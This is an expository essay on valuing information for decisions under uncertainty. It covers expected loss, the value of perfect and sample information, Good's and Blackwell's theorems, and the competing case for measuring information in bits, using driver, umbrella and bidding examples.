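# The value of perception, prediction, communication and common sense to an agent deciding under uncertainty

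## How a decision under uncertainty is described and scored

People and machines make most of their decisions without knowing all the relevant facts. A doctor chooses a treatment without being certain of the disease, and a self-driving car changes lanes without a view of every vehicle around it. Decision theory, which is part of mathematics, economics and philosophy, studies how to choose well under this kind of uncertainty. An *agent* is whatever makes the decision, and may be a person, a company or a computer program.

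An agent can often find out more before it acts, but this takes time, money or computing power. It is therefore useful to know in advance how much a piece of knowledge would help. Information theory, the mathematics behind data compression and telecommunication, has its own measure of knowledge, the bit. Both information theory and decision theory build on probability.

### One driver on one road

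*One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) uses a scene like the following to assign separate values to perception, prediction, communication and common sense. A driver in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road is thinking of moving left. A truck in the middle lane hides a car in the left lane.

The driver perceives when she looks at the truck and sees whether it is braking. She predicts when she guesses from its brake lights that a car she can't see may be pulling in front of it. Communication would be a radio message from the hidden car saying that it is about to change lanes. She also has background knowledge, which Xu calls common sense, that braking trucks and cars cutting in tend to occur together. She uses this knowledge to predict, but she has it even when she can see nothing.

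A *state* is a way the world might be that affects the outcome and that the agent does not control. Here it consists of the observable state $X$, which is what the truck does, and the unobserved state $Y$, which is what the hidden car does. The *action* $u$ is either staying in lane or moving left. The *loss* $\ell(x,y,u)$ measures how badly action $u$ turns out when $X=x$ and $Y=y$. Larger is worse, and a negative loss is a gain. In Xu's example, staying in lane always has loss 0. Moving left has loss −1 if the truck brakes and the hidden car keeps its lane, because the driver then gets the safe lane change she wanted. In every other case, moving left has loss 1, which represents a collision or unsafe driving.

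A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent may observe. "Move left if the truck brakes, otherwise stay" is a policy, and so is "always stay".

### Joint, marginal and conditional probability

The driver can't be sure what the truck and the hidden car will do, but suppose she knows how often each combination occurs. Xu's numbers are these:

| | Hidden car keeps its lane | Hidden car cuts in | Total |
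|---|---|---|---|
| Truck brakes | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Truck does not brake | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

The four inner numbers are the *joint distribution* of $X$ and $Y$. The totals at the edges are the *marginal distributions*. The truck brakes 10% of the time, and the hidden car cuts in 15% of the time. The totals don't show how the two are connected. Someone who had only the totals might treat the truck and the car as *independent*, meaning that knowing what one does doesn't help predict what the other does. They would then calculate the probability that the truck brakes and the car cuts in as 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015. The true probability is 0.06, four times as high. In this setting, background knowledge means knowing the inner numbers and not just the totals.

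A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing on the supposition of another. To get it, divide the joint probability by the total for the thing supposed:

$$P(\text{cuts in} \mid \text{brakes}) = \frac{0.06}{0.10} = 0.6$$

If the truck does not brake, the same division gives 0.09/0.90 = 0.1. For this driver, prediction is just this calculation. Seeing brake lights raises her probability that the hidden car is cutting in from 15% to 60%.

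Often the conditional probabilities one has run the wrong way round. A weather service can look up how often it forecast rain before days that turned out wet. Someone at the front door wants the reverse, the chance of a wet day after a forecast of rain. *Bayes' rule* converts one into the other:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}$$

An online textbook of artificial intelligence has suitable numbers, in artint.info's *Sequential Decisions*. It rains on 30% of days. The forecast is "rainy" before 60% of the wet days and before 10% of the dry ones. Out of 100 days, then, 30 are wet and 18 of those had a rainy forecast; 70 are dry and 7 of those had one too. That makes 25 rainy forecasts, 18 of them right:

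$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{rainy forecast}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.3}{0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.18}{0.25} = 0.72$$

### Expected loss, risk and an umbrella

The person at the door has to decide whether to take an umbrella. There are two actions and two kinds of weather, so four losses:

| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 80 | 30 |
| Leave it | 0 | 100 |

The textbook lists utilities, which are higher for better outcomes, so each loss here is 100 minus the textbook's figure. The agent evidently hates carrying an umbrella on a dry day almost as much as getting soaked.

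The *expected loss* of an action is the average of its possible losses, each weighted by its probability:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(X,Y,u)] = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\ell(x,y,u)$$

Without a forecast, taking the umbrella has expected loss 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65. Leaving it has expected loss 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 = 30, so he should leave it. The *risk* is the expected loss of the best choice, given what the agent knows and uses. Here the risk is 30.

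Now suppose he hears the forecast before deciding. The forecast is the observable state and the weather is the unobserved one. After a rainy forecast the chance of rain is 0.72, so taking the umbrella has expected loss 0.28 × 80 + 0.72 × 30 = 44, against 72 for leaving it, and he should take it. The other two forecasts are "sunny", which comes before 70% of dry days and 15% of wet ones, and "cloudy", which comes before 20% of dry days and 25% of wet ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance of rain is about 8% after "sunny" and 35% after "cloudy". Both are below about 53%, where the two actions have equal expected loss, so after either forecast he should still leave the umbrella at home.

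Each of the three forecasts can be paired with either action, so there are eight policies. The best is to take the umbrella only when the forecast is rainy. Its expected loss, or risk, is the average of the expected losses under each forecast, weighted by how often that forecast occurs. Sunny forecasts contribute 4.5, cloudy ones 7.5 and rainy ones 11 (a quarter of 44), for a total of 23.

We calculate risk from the true probabilities, whether or not the agent uses them. Suppose he has no forecast and wrongly believes that it rains on 60% of days. Taking the umbrella then looks better to him, with an expected loss of 50 against 60 for leaving it, so he takes it every time. But it really rains on 30% of days, so his average loss is 65. His beliefs affect his loss only through the action he picks. The difference between an agent's probabilities and the true ones will matter a good deal, because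 an agent can also go wrong in subtler ways, for instance by treating two connected things as independent.

The sizes of the losses matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows this with another umbrella example, which has a 60% chance of rain and uses utilities instead of losses. If being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4. Adding the same amount to every value, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which action is best, so a loss has no natural unit. A risk of 30 could mean 30 dollars, 30 minutes of discomfort, or 30 points on an invented scale.

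This all assumes that the act neither changes the state nor is evidence about it, just as carrying an umbrella neither changes the weather nor helps predict it. When an act is evidence about the state, decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use in the average, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. That dispute doesn't affect the driver and umbrella examples.

### Uncertainty in bits

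Information theory uses only the probabilities, without regard to actions, losses or what a message is about. Its unit is the *bit*. As Pinkard and Waller (2022) explain in *A visual introduction to information theory*, an agent gains one bit each time it rules out half of the remaining probability. Learning that something with probability 1/4 has happened therefore gives it 2 bits. In general, an outcome with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so rare outcomes carry more than common ones.

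*Entropy* is the average of this quantity over everything that might happen:

$$H(X) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{1}{P(x)}$$

Pinkard and Waller's example is an urn in which half the marbles are blue, a quarter gray, an eighth yellow and an eighth green. Drawing a blue marble gives 1 bit of information, a gray one 2 bits, and a yellow or green one 3 bits. The average, weighted by probability, is the entropy, 1.75 bits. This is also the smallest average number of binary digits per draw needed to record a long run of draws without ambiguity. If the four colors were equally common, the entropy would be 2 bits.

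A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Take instead a coin with a 10% chance of heads. Heads would carry 3.32 bits, but it seldom comes up; tails carries only 0.152 bits. The entropy is

$$0.1 \times 3.32 + 0.9 \times 0.152 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits.}$$

The biased coin is more predictable than a fair one, so tossing it gives less information. The truck on the road also brakes with probability 10%, so the entropy is the same, 0.47 bits, but the consequences are much greater.

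*Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty about one quantity that remains, on average, after learning another:

$$H(Y \mid X) = \sum_x P(x)\,H(Y \mid X=x)$$

Before the driver looks, the hidden car's behavior has an entropy of 0.61 bits. If she sees the truck brake, the chance of a car cutting in becomes 60%, which is close to even, and the entropy rises to 0.97 bits. If she sees no braking, the chance is 10% and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. The truck brakes with probability 0.1, so the average entropy after looking is 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 0.52 bits. A single observation can therefore leave an agent less certain, but the average over all possible observations is never higher than the entropy before looking. The joint entropy of truck and car is the truck's entropy plus the car's average remaining entropy once the truck's behavior is known, $H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y \mid X)$, or 0.47 + 0.52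 = 0.99 bits. *Financial Information Theory* (2025) derives this chain rule by splitting each joint probability into a marginal times a conditional one.

*Mutual information* is the average drop in uncertainty:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

For the driver, the mutual information is 0.61 − 0.52 = 0.09 bits. This is small, even though brake lights change her estimate sharply, because the truck rarely brakes. Mutual information is the same in both directions and is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent.

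The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far a believed distribution $q$ is from the true one $p$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017) illustrates divergence with an endless deck of cards. You believe that the four suits are equally common, but somebody has removed all the black cards. Each red suit then has true probability 1/2 where you expected 1/4, and the divergence is 1 bit. The divergence works as a rate of surprise. Over 100 draws, the deck you believed in would produce an all-red run with probability $2^{-100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the belief is exactly right. Swapping the two distributions changes the answer, so the divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. Someone who is certain that the deck is all red when it is normal has an infinite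 divergence, because they will eventually draw a card they had ruled out.

Mutual information is a special case of divergence. *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience* (2013) describes it as the divergence of the true joint distribution from the product of the marginals. For the truck and the hidden car this is again 0.09 bits, so the same number also measures how wrong it is to treat them as independent.

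The last tool brings the bits back to decisions. Suppose that the action is itself a forecast, a probability $q(x)$ for each possible outcome. *Log loss* penalizes the forecast according to the probability it gave to what then happened:

$$\ell(x,q) = -\log_2 q(x)$$

A forecaster who gives heads a 10% chance has a log loss of 3.32 bits if heads comes up and 0.152 bits if it doesn't. If 10% is the true chance, the average loss is 0.47 bits, which is the entropy of the coin. A forecast of 50% has a loss of exactly 1 bit every time. The extra 0.53 bits is the divergence between the true probabilities and that forecast. In general, the expected log loss of a forecast $q$ when the true distribution is $p$ is the entropy plus the divergence, $H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$, so the best forecast is the true distribution, and the risk that remains is the entropy. Chodrow therefore also defines entropy as the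 smallest expected log loss that a forecaster can achieve.

For a forecaster playing that game, bits and losses are the same thing. The person at the front door isn't scored on his probabilities, but he minds getting wet or carrying an umbrella for nothing. Hearing the forecast cuts his uncertainty about rain by 0.24 bits, from 0.88 to 0.64, and his risk from 30 to 23, in whatever unit he measures his annoyance. This raises the question of what a given piece of knowledge is worth to an agent, and in what unit.

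## The view that information is worth the loss it prevents

Statisticians and business theorists of the 1950s and 1960s held that knowledge is worth the loss it allows an agent to avoid, in whatever unit the agent measures loss. The man with the umbrella has a risk of 30 without the forecast and 23 with it, so the forecast is worth 7 to him.

All of that 7 comes from the rainy forecasts. After a sunny or cloudy one he leaves the umbrella at home, as he would have done without a forecast. Over 100 days he gets 25 rainy forecasts. On 18 of those days it rains, and because he took the umbrella he loses 30 instead of 100. On the other 7 it stays dry, and he loses 80 instead of nothing. He saves 18 × 70 = 1,260 and loses an extra 7 × 80 = 560, a net gain of 700, or 7 a day. The sunny forecasts lower his estimate of the chance of rain from 30% to 8%, but they are worth nothing to him because, on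 this view, a signal has value only through the actions it changes.

### Perfect information and sample information

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's textbook *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) helped make two versions of this calculation standard. The *expected value of perfect information* is the fall in risk if the agent could learn the whole state before acting:

$$\text{EVPI} = \min_u \mathbb{E}[\ell(X,Y,u)] - \mathbb{E}\big[\min_u \ell(X,Y,u)\big]$$

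In the first term the agent picks one action without knowing the state, while in the second it learns the state and then picks the best action for it. With a perfect forecast, the umbrella man would lose 30 on wet days and 0 on dry ones, an average of 9. Perfect information is therefore worth 30 − 9 = 21 to him.

Real signals are seldom perfect. The *expected value of sample information* is the fall in risk from a signal $X$ that may leave some doubt about $Y$:

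$$\text{EVSI} = \min_u \mathbb{E}[\ell(X,Y,u)] - \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min_u \mathbb{E}[\ell(X,Y,u)\mid X]\big]$$

The name "sample value" comes from statistics, where the signal might be a customer survey or a medical trial. The weather forecast has a sample value of 7, a third of the perfect value. The perfect value is easier to calculate because it doesn't depend on how reliable any particular signal is. It is also an upper limit on what any signal is worth, so a study that costs more than the perfect value isn't worth buying, however good it is.

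### Howard's bidding problem

Ronald Howard, an engineer who helped found decision analysis, applied the idea to industrial espionage in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. A construction company is competing for a government contract that will go to the lowest sealed bid. The company doesn't know what the work will cost it or what the lowest rival bid will be. Howard asks how much the company should pay a spy to find out that bid.

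Suppose that the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to \$1 million, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to \$2 million, independently of the cost. With all amounts in millions, a bid of $b$ wins with probability $1 - b/2$ and earns $b - 1/2$ on average if it wins. The expected profit is

$$\left(b - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{b}{2}\right),$$

which is greatest at $b = 1.25$. The company bids \$1.25 million, has a 37.5% chance of winning, and expects to make \$281,250.

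If a spy gives it the exact rival bid, the company bids just below that figure whenever it is above \$500,000, the average cost of the work, and otherwise lets the contract go. Its expected profit doubles. The same method gives a value for other things it might learn:

| What the company learns before bidding | Expected profit | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | \$281,250 | – |
| Whether its cost is above \$500,000 | \$289,063 | \$7,813 |
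| Its exact cost | \$291,667 | \$10,417 |
| Whether the lowest rival bid is above \$1 million | \$312,500 | \$31,250 |
| The exact lowest rival bid | \$562,500 | \$281,250 |
| Both the exact cost and the exact rival bid | \$583,333 | \$302,083 |

The value of a signal depends on what the agent already knows. The exact cost and the exact rival bid are worth \$291,667 in total when valued separately, but \$302,083 together. A cost estimate is worth \$20,833 to a company that already has the spy's report, twice what it is worth to a company without the report, because the company can then tell when a contract it could win would lose money.

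The spy's vaguer hint is worth something only because it can change the company's bid. If the company hears that the rival bid is above \$1 million, its best bid is still \$1.25 million, the same as without the hint. The whole \$31,250 comes from hearing that the rival bid is lower. The company then cuts its bid to \$750,000 and gets a one-in-four chance of winning a contract it would otherwise have been sure to lose.

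Each of the two yes-or-no answers in the table carries exactly one bit, but the answer about the rival bid is worth four times as much as the one about the cost. *Economics of Information Systems* (1969), by the economist Jacob Marschak, quotes a similar objection by Howard to Shannon's measure. Howard wrote that if losing everything in the stock market and having whale steak for dinner are equally probable, news of either event carries the same information under that measure. He concluded that no theory based only on the probabilities of outcomes, and not their consequences, could describe how much uncertainty matters to a decision maker.

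Howard acknowledged that the early information theorists had stressed this limitation themselves, so he was criticizing the use of their measure outside communication engineering. By then, as Marschak points out, Shannon had stopped treating all errors in communication as equally bad and had introduced a "fidelity criterion", which is in effect a loss.

### Why free information can't have negative value

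The umbrella man is worse off for having heard the forecast on 7 days out of 100. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a three-page note proving that, under certain assumptions, a signal can't leave an agent worse off on average, even if it does harm on some occasions. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both follow correctly from the evidence they use.

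The proof compares two risks. If the agent acts without looking, it has to choose one action for every case:

$$R_{\text{now}} = \min_u \sum_x \sum_y P(x,y)\,\ell(x,y,u)$$

If it looks first, it can choose a different action after each signal:

$$R_{\text{look}} = \sum_x P(x)\,\min_u \sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y,u) = \sum_x \min_u \sum_y P(x,y)\,\ell(x,y,u)$$

The two expressions differ only in the order of the minimum and the sum over $x$. An agent that looks could still take the same action after every signal, and would then do as well as one that didn't look. Choosing the best action after each signal can't do worse than that, so $R_{\text{look}} \le R_{\text{now}}$. The two are equal only if one action is best after every possible signal.

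Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. Suppose a government wants to maximize the country's total net income and gives each US state the tax regime that produces the highest total there. The national total is at least as high as it would be under any uniform regime. The US states correspond to the possible signals.

Others had this idea before Good. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of it in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and that Leonard Savage proved a form of it in 1954. Torsell (2024) adds in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931.

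The proof is only a few lines long, but it takes a lot for granted:

1. Looking is free. It costs no money or time, and the agent misses no opportunity by doing it.
2. Looking doesn't change the state, and the agent has the same actions available afterwards. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it.
3. The loss from an action in a given state is the same whether or not the agent has looked. Knowledge is neither pleasant nor unpleasant in itself.
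4. The probabilities of the states don't depend on which action the agent chooses, or on whether it chooses to look.
5. Exactly one of the possible signals will arrive, and the agent will know which one it was.
6. The agent will update on the signal by conditional probability, as Bayes' rule requires.
7. It will then take the action with the lowest expected loss.
8. It is certain in advance that it will do both of these things.
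9. It has a single precise probability for each event and ranks actions by expected loss alone.
10. The same probabilities $P$ appear in both risks. If they are the agent's own, then the theorem is about what the agent expects. For its true risk to fall as well, they must also be the true ones.

Philosophers have found cases where some of these assumptions fail and looking first is a mistake; Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives four.

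The sixth assumption is stronger than it needs to be. An agent may get only a glimpse, which makes something more probable but nothing certain. Skyrms describes a result by Paul Graves that extends the theorem to such cases. The agent must regard the coming change in its beliefs as genuine learning. This means that its present probability for something, on the supposition that it will later give it a probability of 70%, must be 70%. It follows that its present probability is the average of those it may have later. An agent that expects to be brainwashed doesn't meet this condition.

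### When one signal is better for every decision

Good's theorem compares a signal with no signal. Suppose instead that the weather service saves effort by merging its "sunny" and "cloudy" forecasts into "not rainy". The umbrella man loses nothing, because he did the same thing after either forecast.

Merging the "sunny" and "cloudy" forecasts into "not rainy" might matter more to a market trader. She loses 25 if she covers her stall, whatever the weather, and 100 if she leaves it uncovered and it rains, so she should cover it whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. With three forecasts, she leaves it uncovered only after "sunny", and her risk is 16.1. With two, the chance of rain after "not rainy" is 16%, so she leaves it uncovered on cloudy days too, and her risk rises to 18.3. The merger cannot lower anyone's risk, and it raises the risk for some people.

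Merging is a simple case of *garbling*. To garble a signal is to replace it with another one, perhaps at random, using only the signal itself and no further knowledge of the state. If $\mu(a\mid y)$ is the probability of the original signal $a$ in state $y$, then the garbled signal $b$ has probability

$$\nu(b\mid y) = \sum_a \mu(a\mid y)\,Q(b\mid a),$$

where $Q(b\mid a)$ is the probability of replacing $a$ with $b$. It must be the same in every state.

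QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* has an example with two states and a signal that takes three values. The values have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the other. Garbling replaces the middle value with one of the outer two, chosen by a fair coin toss, which leaves a two-valued signal that points to the right state 75% of the time. If the states are equally likely at first, the original signal can move the probability of the first state to 86%, 50% or 14%, but the garbled one can move it only to 75% or 25%. Garbling averages beliefs, which pulls them toward the starting point, and no further processing of the garbled signal can raise the 75% to 86%.

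The statistician David Blackwell proved that one signal is at least as good as another for every set of actions, every loss and every prior probability exactly when the second is a garbled copy of the first.

Half of this result is easy to prove, because an agent with the original signal can garble it and then follow any policy designed for the garbled version, so it can always do at least as well. The other half uses geometry. Suppose that no garbling of $\mu$ reproduces $\nu$. The garblings of $\mu$ form a convex set, meaning that any random mixture of two of them is also a garbling of $\mu$. Since $\nu$ lies outside this set, a flat boundary separates the two. The boundary's coefficients, one for each combination of state and signal, serve as a table of losses for a decision in which $\nu$ is strictly better than $\mu$.

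In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) proved the easy half in general but the hard half only for two states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) credited Sherman and Stein with extending the result to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and gave a new proof without that restriction.

The condition is very strict, and most pairs of signals don't meet it in either direction. For example, a disease that half of all patients have might have two tests. The sensitive test is positive for everyone who is ill, but also for half of the healthy. The specific test is positive for only half of the ill, but never for the healthy. A doctor with a cheap and harmless drug might prescribe it whenever the chance of illness is above 20%. The specific test is useless to her, because even a negative result leaves a one-in-three chance of illness and she prescribes the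 drug regardless. The sensitive test is useful, because a negative result shows that the patient is healthy. A surgeon who operates only if the chance is above 80% has the opposite preference. A positive result on the sensitive test raises the chance to only two in three, so he wouldn't operate, while a positive result on the specific test makes illness certain.

Neither test is a garbling of the other, so which one is more informative depends on the decision it is used for. This is a serious limitation for anyone who has to design a sensor or a survey before knowing who will use it, though not for Howard's construction company, which knows its own losses.

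### An entropy for every loss

In 1962 the statistician Morris DeGroot connected all this with entropy. Take any loss and plot the lowest expected loss that an agent can achieve against its beliefs $p$:

$$H_\ell(p) = \min_u \sum_y p(y)\,\ell(y,u)$$

This function measures how much loss the agent's uncertainty causes in that decision. DeGroot called such functions uncertainty functions. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) calls this one the entropy of the loss.

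For the umbrella man, let $p$ be the chance of rain. Leaving the umbrella has expected loss $100p$, and taking it has expected loss $80 - 50p$. These are two straight lines, and the generalized entropy follows whichever is lower. It rises from 0 when he is sure of a dry day to about 53 when the chance of rain is 53%, and then falls to 30 when he is sure of rain. That last 30 is a cost of bad weather, not of uncertainty. If we subtract the loss that he couldn't avoid even with perfect knowledge, we get a tent-shaped function that is zero at both ends:

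$$C(p) = \min\{70p,\; 80(1-p)\}$$

At $p = 0.3$ it equals 21, which is the value of perfect information again.

Other losses give other curves. Log loss gives Shannon's entropy, and squared error in estimating a number gives the variance. If the agent has to guess the state and loses 1 for a wrong guess, the curve gives the probability that its best guess is wrong.

All these functions are *concave*, meaning that the straight line between any two points on the curve never goes above it. They are concave because each action's expected loss is a straight line when plotted against the agent's belief, and the agent always takes the action with the lowest expected loss. The agent's possible beliefs after a signal average out to its belief before the signal, so concavity guarantees that its uncertainty can't go up on average, which is Good's theorem in another form. The expected value of a signal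 is the average fall in $H_\ell$.

The construction also works in reverse. *Changes in Utility as Information* notes that every suitably regular measure of this shape arises from some decision problem. With two states, we can construct such a problem from a concave curve by treating each of its tangent lines as an action. The line's heights at the two ends are the action's losses in the two states. At every point, the lowest tangent line has the same height as the curve. Applying this procedure to Shannon's curve recovers log loss. Log loss has some special properties, but other losses also have entropies.

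Blackwell's theorem implies that one signal is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when it reduces every concave uncertainty function by at least as much on average. Shannon's entropy is only one of these functions, so reducing entropy by at least as many bits is necessary but not sufficient for a signal to be at least as good for every decision.

### Which measures of information belong to a decision

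Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, start with a formula for the amount of information in a piece of news and ask whether there is any decision in which that formula gives the value of the news. If there is, they call the formula a *valid* measure of information.

They value a single piece of news after it has arrived, and not a source of news in advance. Suppose that it moves an agent's belief from $q$ to $p$, and let $u_q$ and $u_p$ be the best actions under each. The value of the news is the loss that the agent avoids by switching, as judged by its new belief:

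$$v(p,q) = \mathbb{E}_p[\ell(Y,u_q)] - \mathbb{E}_p[\ell(Y,u_p)]$$

For the umbrella man, a rainy forecast is worth 72 − 44 = 28 and the others are worth 0. Rainy forecasts come a quarter of the time, so the average is again 7.

A measure is valid if and only if it has three properties:

- News that doesn't change the agent's belief contains no information.
- No news contains a negative amount of information.
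- If the agent receives two signals one after the other, the expected total doesn't depend on which comes first.

The last property rules out some natural measures of information. For example, an agent might give a state a probability of 0.5 and measure information by how far that probability moves. One signal reveals the truth, and a weaker signal moves the probability to 0.25 or 0.75. If the revealing signal comes first, the probability moves by 0.5 and the weaker signal then adds nothing. If the weaker signal comes first, the probability moves by 0.25, and the revealing signal then moves it by another 0.375 on average, for a total of 0.625. Because the order matters, this measure isn't the value of news in any decision. Squared distance satisfies the property, since it totals 0.25 on average in either order. Frankel and Kamenica prove that no true distance does, where a true distance is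 symmetric and never makes a detour shorter than the direct route. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is valid, but it isn't a distance in this sense.

The ban on negative amounts also rules out the common practice of measuring a piece of news by how much it reduces entropy. When the driver saw the truck brake, her entropy about the hidden car rose from 0.61 to 0.97 bits, so by that measure she received −0.36 bits. The divergence between her new and old beliefs is +0.77 bits. The two measures differ for this piece of news, but both average 0.09 bits over everything she might see. The paper shows that each valid measure of uncertainty has exactly one valid measure of information for which the expected amount of information equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Entropy is paired with Kullback-Leibler divergence, and variance with squared distance.

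The paper's simplest example is a choice between two actions, one better when the probability of some state is above 0.5 and the other when it is below. Information that raises the agent's probability from 0.49 to 0.9 makes it switch actions, and is worth 0.4 on the paper's scale. If the agent starts at 0.51 instead, information that raises its probability to 0.9 is worth nothing, because it would have taken the right action anyway. The two pieces of information are nearly the same size in bits, at 0.55 and 0.51.

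Frankel and Kamenica show that when there are only two states, every valid measure is a weighted sum over choices like this one, each with a single cutoff. Weighting every cutoff equally gives a multiple of the variance. Shannon's entropy gives a cutoff $r$ the weight $1/(r(1-r))$, which grows without limit near 0 and 1, where an agent acts only if it is almost certain. The total weight is infinite, so no decision with finite losses has Shannon's entropy as its cost of uncertainty. Log loss does, but only because its penalty is infinite when a forecaster rules out something that then happens.

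## The view that information can be measured in bits, whatever the decision

Howard could put a price on the spy's report because he knew how the construction company would use it. A physicist who measures the half-life of an isotope may not know whether the result will be used to treat cancer, to date a rock, or not at all. She has no table of losses, but she still has to decide which experiment to run.

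One way to value a signal is by its mutual information with whatever the agent wants to know, regardless of the decision she faces. Howard objected that this ignores the stakes. Arguments for the measure draw on statistics, a theorem about losses, and gambling.

### Lindley's measure

The statistician Dennis Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, scored an experiment by how much it is expected to reduce the entropy of the experimenter's beliefs about an unknown quantity $Y$. This score is the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ between the experiment's result $X$ and $Y$. He meant it for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". It is now usually called *expected information gain*, though statisticians also call it Lindley's measure. According to Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information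 About Parameter and Prediction*, statisticians use it to choose prior distributions and models as well as experiments.

Lindley's measure requires a prior but no losses, and once the prior is fixed it can rank any two experiments about the same unknown. Blackwell's criterion can't rank some pairs, such as the sensitive and specific tests for a disease. If half of all patients are ill, Lindley's measure gives each test 0.31 bits. If only one patient in ten is ill, it gives the specific test 0.19 bits and the sensitive one 0.09.

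A measure of information that leaves out losses can still be useful to people who will later have losses to consider. Lindley (1977), in *The distinction between inference and decision*, pointed out that every decision that depends on $Y$ requires the probabilities of $Y$ given the data. A scientist can therefore work out those probabilities before anyone knows what the decisions will be.

That is a good reason to publish the probabilities, but it doesn't by itself justify reducing them to their entropy, since variance or the chance of a wrong guess would also give a single number. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) argues that no single number can capture everything an experiment tells us about an unknown, and treats Lindley's measure as one valid choice among many. Anyone defending bits in particular needs an argument that rules out the alternatives.

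### A condition that only bits satisfy

*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) defines the benefit of a signal as the reduction in risk it allows, as decision theorists do, but without specifying a loss function. It then imposes one condition, the data processing axiom.

Suppose we replace the target $Y$ with a summary $T$ of it that is *sufficient*, meaning that once we know $T$, the rest of $Y$ gives no further information about the signal $X$. The axiom requires that this replacement not increase the benefit of the signal.

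For example, in a place where half of all days are dry, a quarter have drizzle and a quarter have a downpour, a forecast of "wet" comes before 80% of the wet days and 20% of the dry ones. The forecast can't distinguish drizzle from downpour, so merging them into "wet" loses none of the information it gives about the weather.

An agent now guesses the weather and loses 1 if it is wrong. With three kinds of weather, it is right 50% of the time without the forecast and 60% with it, because after a "wet" forecast it still has to choose between drizzle and downpour. The benefit is 0.1. With two kinds, it is right 50% of the time without the forecast and 80% with it, so the benefit is 0.3. The forecast is no better in the second case, but its benefit is three times as large, which violates the axiom. Under log loss, the benefit is 0.28 bits in both cases.

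Jiao and colleagues argue that without the axiom there would be no single answer to how much a signal helps, since $Y$ and $T$ contain the same information about it. The replacement also works in reverse. Someone who knows only that a day was wet can toss a coin to label it "drizzle" or "downpour", and the labels will be related to the forecast exactly as the real weather is. So the benefit can't fall either, and must stay the same. If the axiom covered merging but not this random splitting, other entropies would also satisfy it, such as the sum of the square roots of the probabilities.

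If the target has at least three possible values, the theorem is that any benefit satisfying the axiom equals the mutual information, up to a constant factor. For exactly three values, with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the proof runs roughly as follows:

1. The benefit of a signal is the average fall in the entropy of the loss, $H_\ell$, which is DeGroot's result. Adding a linear function of the probabilities to $H_\ell$ doesn't change this average, so we can ignore linear terms.
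2. Renaming the values of the target loses nothing, so the benefit can't depend on the names. $H_\ell$ must therefore be symmetric in the three probabilities.
3. Take a signal that changes the total $p_1+p_2$ but never the proportion between $p_1$ and $p_2$. Merging the first two values mustn't change its benefit. If we plot $H_\ell$ against the total, the curve must therefore bend in the same way whatever the proportion is, and two curves that bend in the same way differ only by a straight line. If $s$ is the total and $t$ is the first value's share of it, this gives
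$$H_\ell(p_1,p_2,p_3) = E(s) + s\,U(t)$$
for some functions $E$ and $U$. Here $E$ is the uncertainty about whether the target is in the merged group, and $U$ is the uncertainty about which member of the group it is.
4. By symmetry, we could have grouped the second value with the third instead. The total $s$ is $1-p_3$ in the first grouping and $1-p_1$ in the second, and the two ways of splitting up the uncertainty must agree:
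$$E(1-p_3) + (1-p_3)\,U\!\left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_3}\right) = E(1-p_1) + (1-p_1)\,U\!\left(\frac{p_3}{1-p_1}\right)$$

Mathematicians had already solved this equation, which is related to the fundamental equation of information theory. Apart from linear terms, its only solutions are multiples of Shannon's entropy for two outcomes. Substituting these solutions into step 3 gives Shannon's entropy for three outcomes, and symmetry extends the result to any larger number.

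The argument fails for a target with only two values, because merging them leaves nothing to predict. The only replacement left is to rename the values, so any symmetric concave curve satisfies the axiom, including the curves for squared error and for wrong guesses. The hidden car either keeps its lane or cuts in, so the theorem gives the driver no reason to measure information in bits.

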